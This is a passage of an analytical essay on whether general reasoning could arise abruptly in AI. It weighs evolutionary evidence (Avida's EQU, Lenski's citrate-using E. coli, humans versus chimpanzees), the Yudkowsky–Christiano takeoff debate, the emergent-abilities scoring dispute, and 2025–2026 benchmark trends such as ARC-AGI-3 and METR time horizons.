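EQU itself appeared abruptly. In 19 of the 23 populations, the first program that could perform it differed from its parent by a single mutation, and in the other four by two. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the first successful program had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them left it unable to perform EQU. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so the last mutation completed a mechanism whose parts had mostly formed for other reasons.

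This is strong evidence against the claim that useful stages must be partly capable of the final task. The parent programs were good at logic, but none of them received any reward for EQU. Someone who measured only EQU would have seen no progress until the function was complete.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that could lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such functions. The reply is fair, but the experiment shows only what happens when such functions exist and doesn't measure how often they do.

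### Harmful steps on the way

The most closely studied line of descent went through 111 genetic changes before it could perform EQU. Of these, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Most of the harmful changes did little damage, but the one immediately before EQU destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half.

Only two programs ever had this damaged version. One of their offspring then acquired the mutation that produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the successful program, EQU disappeared, so the function depended on the earlier damage. The EQU mutation also removed the program's ability to perform AND. By the table of rewards, gaining EQU and losing AND multiplied its energy by 32 ÷ 4 = 8, which more than made up for the loss from the harmful mutation.

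In five of the 23 populations, the change just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those EQU depended on it. Evolution can therefore sometimes get past a harmful step that would stop a search in which every step had to help. However, most of the 23 populations did not need a harmful change at that point, and no population evolved EQU when only EQU was rewarded, which left a much wider gap to cross without rewards.

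### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

Living bacteria provide a similar case. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of *E. coli*. Each day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about 12 times as many molecules of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

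*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that for more than 30,000 generations, none of the 12 populations used the citrate, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one had begun to use it. The other 11 still could not after 60,000 generations.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012), Blount, Barrick and colleagues found the mutation responsible. *E. coli* has a gene for a transporter that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally silent when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters and placed one copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The transporter had an earlier use, as in Darwin's answer, and one mutation made it useful in new conditions.

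At first, the new ability to use citrate was extremely weak. When the researchers built the same arrangement into a related strain, the strain took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, and then grew poorly. That delay is much longer than the 24 hours between transfers to fresh liquid in the main experiment. Later mutations made citrate use much more efficient, and by generation 33,000 the population was several times larger.

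One important later mutation switched on a second transporter, which recovers a useful substance that the first expels in exchange for citrate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025) notes that another laboratory strain, K12, does not need this mutation because it can already switch on the second transporter. The number of steps a population still needs therefore depends on where it starts. Similarly, a product of three parts rises quickly as the third grows if the other two have already grown.

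The citrate users did go through a partly capable stage, but someone who tracked only population size would have missed it. They would have seen the large increase about 1,500 generations after weak citrate use appeared, and learned nothing from it about the tens of thousands of generations before.

### How the population became ready

The researchers restarted evolution from 270 bacteria frozen at different times to find out whether earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve. It evolved again 17 times, always from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. Something had changed before then, although the bacteria showed no sign of growing on citrate.

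Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, tested what had changed. They inserted the transporter gene, with its new switch, into bacteria from different times. Each modified strain then competed with a matching strain that lacked the working gene. On the line that led to citrate use, the results were:

| Age of the bacteria | Average effect of the new gene on fitness |
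|---|---|
| The ancestor and other early bacteria | +1.7% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% |

The first and last figures are too uncertain to show that the gene was more useful at the end than at the start. Surprisingly, it probably helped slightly from the beginning. Leon and colleagues argue that citrate users could not succeed then because they were outcompeted by bacteria with other mutations that improved growth on glucose by much more. Some adaptations to glucose then apparently made the citrate mutation harmful. By the time later changes had made it useful again, large improvements on glucose had become rare, so a 2% advantage was enough.

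Some of the preparation was probably useful in its own right. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, identified an earlier mutation in the gene *gltA* that helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of their glucose consumption. Selection could therefore favour this mutation long before it helped with citrate. Removing it from the earliest known citrate user made the new transporter arrangement highly harmful.

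Useful stages do not always lead towards the next ability. During the harmful period, which lasted at least 10,000 generations, adaptations that improved growth on glucose made citrate use harder to evolve. Similarly, a strategy that BERT learned early in training prevented a sudden rise in syntactic attention later.

The delay also depended on how strongly the environment favored citrate use. In other experiments, researchers left *E. coli* for days or weeks with citrate as their only carbon source, and strong citrate users evolved within eight weeks, compared with about 15 years in Lenski's experiment. A weak ability to use citrate helps bacteria far more when they cannot otherwise grow. Similarly, a reasoning circuit that hardly helps to predict ordinary text might develop much faster when training consists mostly of reasoning problems.

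Citrate use is a modest change, however, because the main part already existed and a few mutations put it to use. The experiment shows that hidden preparation can precede a large effect, but it is little help in estimating how much preparation a general reasoning procedure would need.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best-known evolutionary argument for a sudden jump concerns humans. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated it in a discussion of Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which argues that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI.

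Yudkowsky starts from the premise that natural selection could have added only a limited number of genes to our ancestors since they resembled chimpanzees. Those genes spread because they helped with problems such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans. Yet the same kind of brain later mastered nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which our ancestors had faced. Yudkowsky concludes that a small addition to a narrow mind can produce a very general one. He also denies that evolution first passed through minds that were nearly as general but had a tenth of the impact.

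The evidence for that last claim is weak because the relevant intermediates are extinct. Chimpanzees are our relatives, not our ancestors, and species such as *Homo erectus*, which made stone handaxes for more than a million years, came between our common ancestor and modern humans. Comparing living chimpanzees with living humans is like comparing two released models without seeing any checkpoints between them. It shows that a large difference in ability can go with a fairly small genetic difference, but not how quickly the difference in ability arose.

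Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless for building technology because evolution never selected for that kind of usefulness. Species change continuously on the narrow measure that evolution optimises, but they can change very quickly on other measures as a side effect. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more smoothly in AI.

Yudkowsky agreed that the curve should look somewhat different when developers aim for generality. He also said that gradient descent in large transformers may follow a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano expects, because it picks up many shallow patterns quickly. But he objected that a different process does not have to produce a smooth curve, and that Christiano had not worked out what curve it would produce.

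The experiment with evolving programs supports this objection. It rewarded the function EQU more than any other, so EQU was not a side effect, yet it still appeared in one or two mutations. Direct selection makes progress smoother only if a partial version earns part of the reward. The programs gained energy from simpler functions along the way, so their total energy gave some sign of progress even though their success at EQU did not.

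Christiano's point is strongest when developers can measure and reward partial usefulness. It applies less to an ability that barely affects the training objective. General reasoning might be such an ability when a model trains on ordinary text. In that respect, pretraining resembles natural selection more than Christiano's contrast suggests, although developers also test their models and change the training based on the results.

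### Culture as the cause of the human jump

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, instead attributes the human jump to an abrupt increase in the amount of knowledge that one generation could pass to the next. In his view, human brains themselves improved steadily.

In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only slow genetic changes accumulate. Humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If people passed on only one part in 10,000 of what they learned, he calculates, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

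A simple model shows how this could turn a small improvement in brains into a very large effect. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and keeps a share r of what the previous generation knew. Its total knowledge settles at

total knowledge = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

If r is 50%, the total is 2 units. At 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Going from 90% to 99% makes each person only slightly better at learning from others, but it eventually gives the group ten times as much knowledge.

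Pope argues that AI training has no similar bottleneck. In evolution, billions of learning steps took place within each lifetime for every genetic update, and most of the results were lost. AI developers use most of their computing power to train one large model directly. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much as the one before, saving all the earlier work would add only about 11% to the newest model's total, so there would be no large store of lost learning for a new mechanism to recover.

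This is a good reason not to treat the speed of human technological progress as a forecast for a single training run, but it does not fully answer Yudkowsky. Chimpanzees also learn throughout their lives but have not accumulated science, so some difference in the brain must have made human culture possible. If that difference was small, a small change to a mind still had a huge effect, even if it came through culture. Yudkowsky says that the later advances needed no new brain design and so could happen very quickly.

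The two accounts differ more over what happened inside individual brains. Pope says brains' abilities rose smoothly with their size and efficiency, while Yudkowsky thinks evolution reached a design that generalises much more widely. This is hard to settle from the fossil and archaeological records because we cannot test how well extinct ancestors reasoned. On either account, the human case is weak evidence that gradient descent would build a general reasoning procedure in a few steps.

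Pope thinks rapid progress in AI could still come from AI systems that help with AI research, or from systems that seek out the training data they need. Either would create feedback between separate rounds of training or data collection, without requiring a new reasoning procedure to form suddenly within one run. He expects the resulting jump to be smaller than the jump that culture produced.

### How far the comparison with gradient descent holds

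Natural selection acts on very little information about why a variant does well. An organism survives and reproduces with all its mutations together, so a slightly harmful mutation can spread because it happens to accompany a useful one. Gradient descent estimates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts all the weights at once. It can therefore act on improvements far smaller than the 2% advantage of the first citrate-using bacteria, provided that those estimates stand out from sampling noise.

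Network training is also less subject to one cause of long delays in evolution. Bacteria in Lenski's experiment do not exchange genes, so lines with different useful mutations compete until one displaces the other. Early citrate users would have lost to bacteria with better mutations for glucose. In a network, the same update can strengthen components that serve different skills, so a large improvement in one skill need not erase a small improvement in another.

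Natural selection can get past a harmful step more easily than gradient descent can. A population contains many variants, so a few damaged ones can survive long enough to acquire another mutation while the rest continue as before. Gradient descent normally updates only one set of weights, and noise or momentum would rarely carry it past a setback as large as the one just before EQU.

That advantage has limits. Quandt and colleagues say that, in most populations, evolution is likely to follow only paths without harmful intermediate steps. The line that eventually used citrate did not begin using it while the first step was strongly harmful. Gradient descent may also have a gradual way around a barrier that blocks a particular mutation.

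Mutations can also make large changes at once. The citrate gene was duplicated in a single step, and so was each change to an instruction in the programs, so a child could have a function that its parent completely lacked. Gradient descent cannot make such jumps, so evolution gives no reason to expect general reasoning to be sudden in the strictest sense. It better supports the possibility, raised by induction heads, that a short period of training connects parts that already exist for other purposes.

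## What successive AI models show

If a short period of training connected parts that a network already had, most people would find out only when a company released the new model. The change would look less abrupt if the previous model had already come close to general reasoning. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2021, as well as about humans and chimpanzees.

### The dispute over precursors

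Christiano expects a slightly worse system to come before any extremely capable one and to affect the economy and military power almost as much. He therefore predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a precursor but denies that it must have a similar effect. His example is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before the reactor became critical, it was almost critical but had produced hardly any power. Similarly, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed.

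Whether the chain reaction in a reactor grows or dies out depends on how many further fissions each fission causes on average. If the average is 0.999, the reaction shrinks to about one 22,000th of its size over 10,000 rounds, but if it is 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold.

The comparison to a chain reaction works only where there is feedback. A model that does AI research might create such feedback, but one that just answers questions slightly better than the last model does not. Christiano accepts that feedback will matter. He proposes measuring how long each system would take to improve itself drastically without human help, and he guesses that this time will halve roughly every year. If so, a system that needs two years would exist long before one that needs two hours. Yudkowsky agrees that the slower system would come first but doubts that it would come years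 earlier.

Christiano's other replies are about measured performance. Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, as a break in the trend. Christiano checked this using Elo ratings, which estimate players' strength from their results. He estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. A successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind described in 2017 was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012, or 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. Christiano had first called the program five or six years ahead of schedule, but his best guess after this calculation was about ten.

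He attributes the jump to investment. Few people had worked seriously on Go programs before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem, so easy gains remained. He expects fewer jumps in general AI because many companies already spend heavily on it.

Yudkowsky objected that people can always look back and find some quantity that changed smoothly. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would not say in advance what would jump. They discussed a bet on Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Christiano expected its income to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Both complaints seem fair, and together they explain why the argument was hard to settle.

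The Go example also shows that a precursor is a warning only to people who know about it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015, five months before its match against Lee, but DeepMind did not announce the win until January 2016, which gave the public about six weeks' warning. By the time of the match in March, two public forecasting sites put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 65%.

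### How small gains combine

Yudkowsky remarked that a self-driving car that does well in 99% of road situations is almost worthless economically. The same can be true of any job in which every step has to succeed. With independent errors, the success rates are:

| Reliability per step | Success on a 20-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | 7 |
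| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula behind the last column. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps that a model completes half the time is

ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

When a model already gets nearly every step right, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step would look minor on a test of single steps, but it makes that length about ten times greater. The length of task that models complete can therefore grow rapidly even while progress on short tests seems to be slowing.

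The formula also limits how abrupt the change can be. For success on a long task to rise from 1% to 90%, the error rate per step must fall by a factor of about 44, or between five and six halvings, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If the error rate halved every four months, this would take nearly two years. Multiplying the success rates of many steps can make a steady improvement look steeper, but it produces a sudden jump only if the error rate itself falls quickly or the releases are far apart.

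Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues tested them on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then was given one word per turn and had to keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its attempts. With a constant reliability of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

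The models became less accurate as the task went on, partly because their own earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, its accuracy at turn 100 fell further than with a correct record of the same length. Larger models lasted for more turns, but their earlier mistakes still led to more mistakes.

Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, and they could complete far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without written reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100. Changing how a model uses its abilities can therefore have a much larger effect than gradually reducing its errors at each step.

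Long tasks are still difficult for newer models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working three-dimensional worlds. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short sequences. When the same model worked through Codex CLI, a coding tool, its score fell much less.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

Not every jump between models reflects a sudden change in the models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that such abilities cannot be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models.

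Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave a simpler explanation for many of these cases in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and becomes steadily more likely to get each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
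| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Across successive models, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then climbs. A small test makes the climb look more sudden, because a model with a 0.2% chance of answering each question correctly would usually score zero on 100 questions and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models of different sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped for the longer answers. When they instead counted wrong digits in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly. With many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

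They also examined claims of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the claimed abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model rates the correct option most likely. For Google's LaMDA models, jumps under the second rule disappeared when they instead scored the probability the model gave the correct option.

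This is strong evidence that scoring causes some apparent jumps, but later work disputes that it causes all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that several tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into a phonetic alphabet, still show discontinuities under other measures. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. The formula divides the total improvement by the typical improvement from one model to the next. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of only 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump, although the last step clearly is one.

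*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size, testing checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two large multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and a continuous error score all began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Because the last two measures are continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain this threshold. But the improvement may still be gradual over time, because the loss falls slowly late in training and a model may take many steps to move a short way past the threshold.

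*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares networks trained with different random seeds. On an addition task with longer numbers, the results fell into separate clusters, with some networks doing much better than others. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. If larger networks are more likely to land in the better cluster, the average over many seeds could rise smoothly with size even though each network either succeeds or fails. Whether a company that trains only one large model sees a jump would then depend partly on luck.

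*Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as being able to do a task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the choice of measure depends on what it means to master the task, as well as on the mathematics. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a program that almost runs may be useless to the person who asked for it. In such cases, all-or-nothing scoring correctly describes the model's effect, even if it hides how the model got there.

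Partial scores are better for forecasting, because someone who had tracked the accuracy of each digit could have predicted roughly when whole sums would start to come out right. This supports Christiano's view that progress is measurable, but not his claim that a slightly worse system has almost as large an effect. In the table above, a model that gets 70% of digits right has more than three quarters of the final model's accuracy per digit but gets less than a third as many whole answers right.

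### The record up to September 2026

The best AI models' scores have risen steadily on the Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. The top score was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra, a rise of about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the latest model did not visibly depart from that trend.

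The trend has changed before. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. This was an increase in the rate of progress rather than a single leap.

The index supports Christiano's expectation that broad measures improve fairly smoothly when companies invest heavily. But because the index is an average, it can hide a jump in one ability, much as a training loss can.

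Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, rose far more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to test whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to win. People can solve all the games.

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
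| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The best score rose from almost nothing to well over half in about six months. The March figure comes from the foundation's April revision of its launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, and the July figure from its page on Claude Opus 5. The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

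The rise looks much steadier when the scores are converted to odds. A score of 0.50% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 199, 30.16% to about 1 to 2.3, and 62.7% to about 1.7 to 1. The odds roughly tripled each month, both before and after July. However, this trend is fitted to only three points, on a scale chosen after the results were known, which is what Yudkowsky complained about. Nobody had used it in March to predict the September result.

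A new benchmark is most useful if current models fail it, so its first scores will often be close to zero. Models may have been improving at the relevant skills for years before March without solving enough of these games to score much above zero.

A clear precursor in July scored about half as high as Astra, as Christiano would expect. But it came only about six weeks earlier, far less warning than the years he had in mind. Neither of them was predicting benchmark scores over such short periods, so this doesn't settle which of them is right. It does show that knowing there will be a precursor is little help in predicting how much time people will have to react.

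ARC Prize also reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, which its staff call a "more binary-like pattern". Before the launch, they had expected that AI systems might solve a game but need many more actions than a person. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. Partial ability may therefore appear as playing some games well and failing at others, with fewer games solved inefficiently than the staff had expected.

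These games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score would not establish general reasoning. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### Why task-length estimates cannot settle it

Measuring the length of tasks an AI system can complete might seem better suited to the question, because long tasks combine many abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Its estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

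METR's January 2026 report, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time of AI models' time horizons since 2024 at 89 days. If the formula for independent errors held, the success rate on a task of fixed length would then rise from 1% to 90% in about 16 months, which is fast but would leave time to see the ability developing.

The estimates become uninformative for the most capable models, where a sudden change would matter most. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the success rate crosses 50%. If a model completes most of even the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point. A model with a true time horizon of 20 hours might then get results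 much like those of a model with a true time horizon of 200 hours.

A steady trend and a large jump could therefore both produce the result "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks would make it possible to distinguish the two, but they are expensive to create and time because a skilled person has to do each one.

### Finished models and single training runs

All these records compare finished models, which differ in size, data and tools. Christiano thought that usefulness would rise smoothly during development, but that the size of the jumps the public saw would depend on when companies released their models.

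Astra's results show how much can change without new training. ARC Prize tested the model with two harnesses, programs that connect a model to a task and manage its memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier requests, and the software condenses long conversations.

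Scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting, while the best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the weights were the same every time. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare companies' models because the Standard harness gives every model the same interface.

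If the same set of weights can score anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, a jump of that size between two models doesn't prove that the second developed a new reasoning procedure. The first model may already have had most of the necessary abilities but lacked a way to keep track of its work. The steady rise of the Capabilities Index also doesn't show that each model acquired its abilities slowly during training.

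To find out, researchers would have to test many checkpoints from one training run, using the same harness, the same computation per answer and a continuous measure of success.
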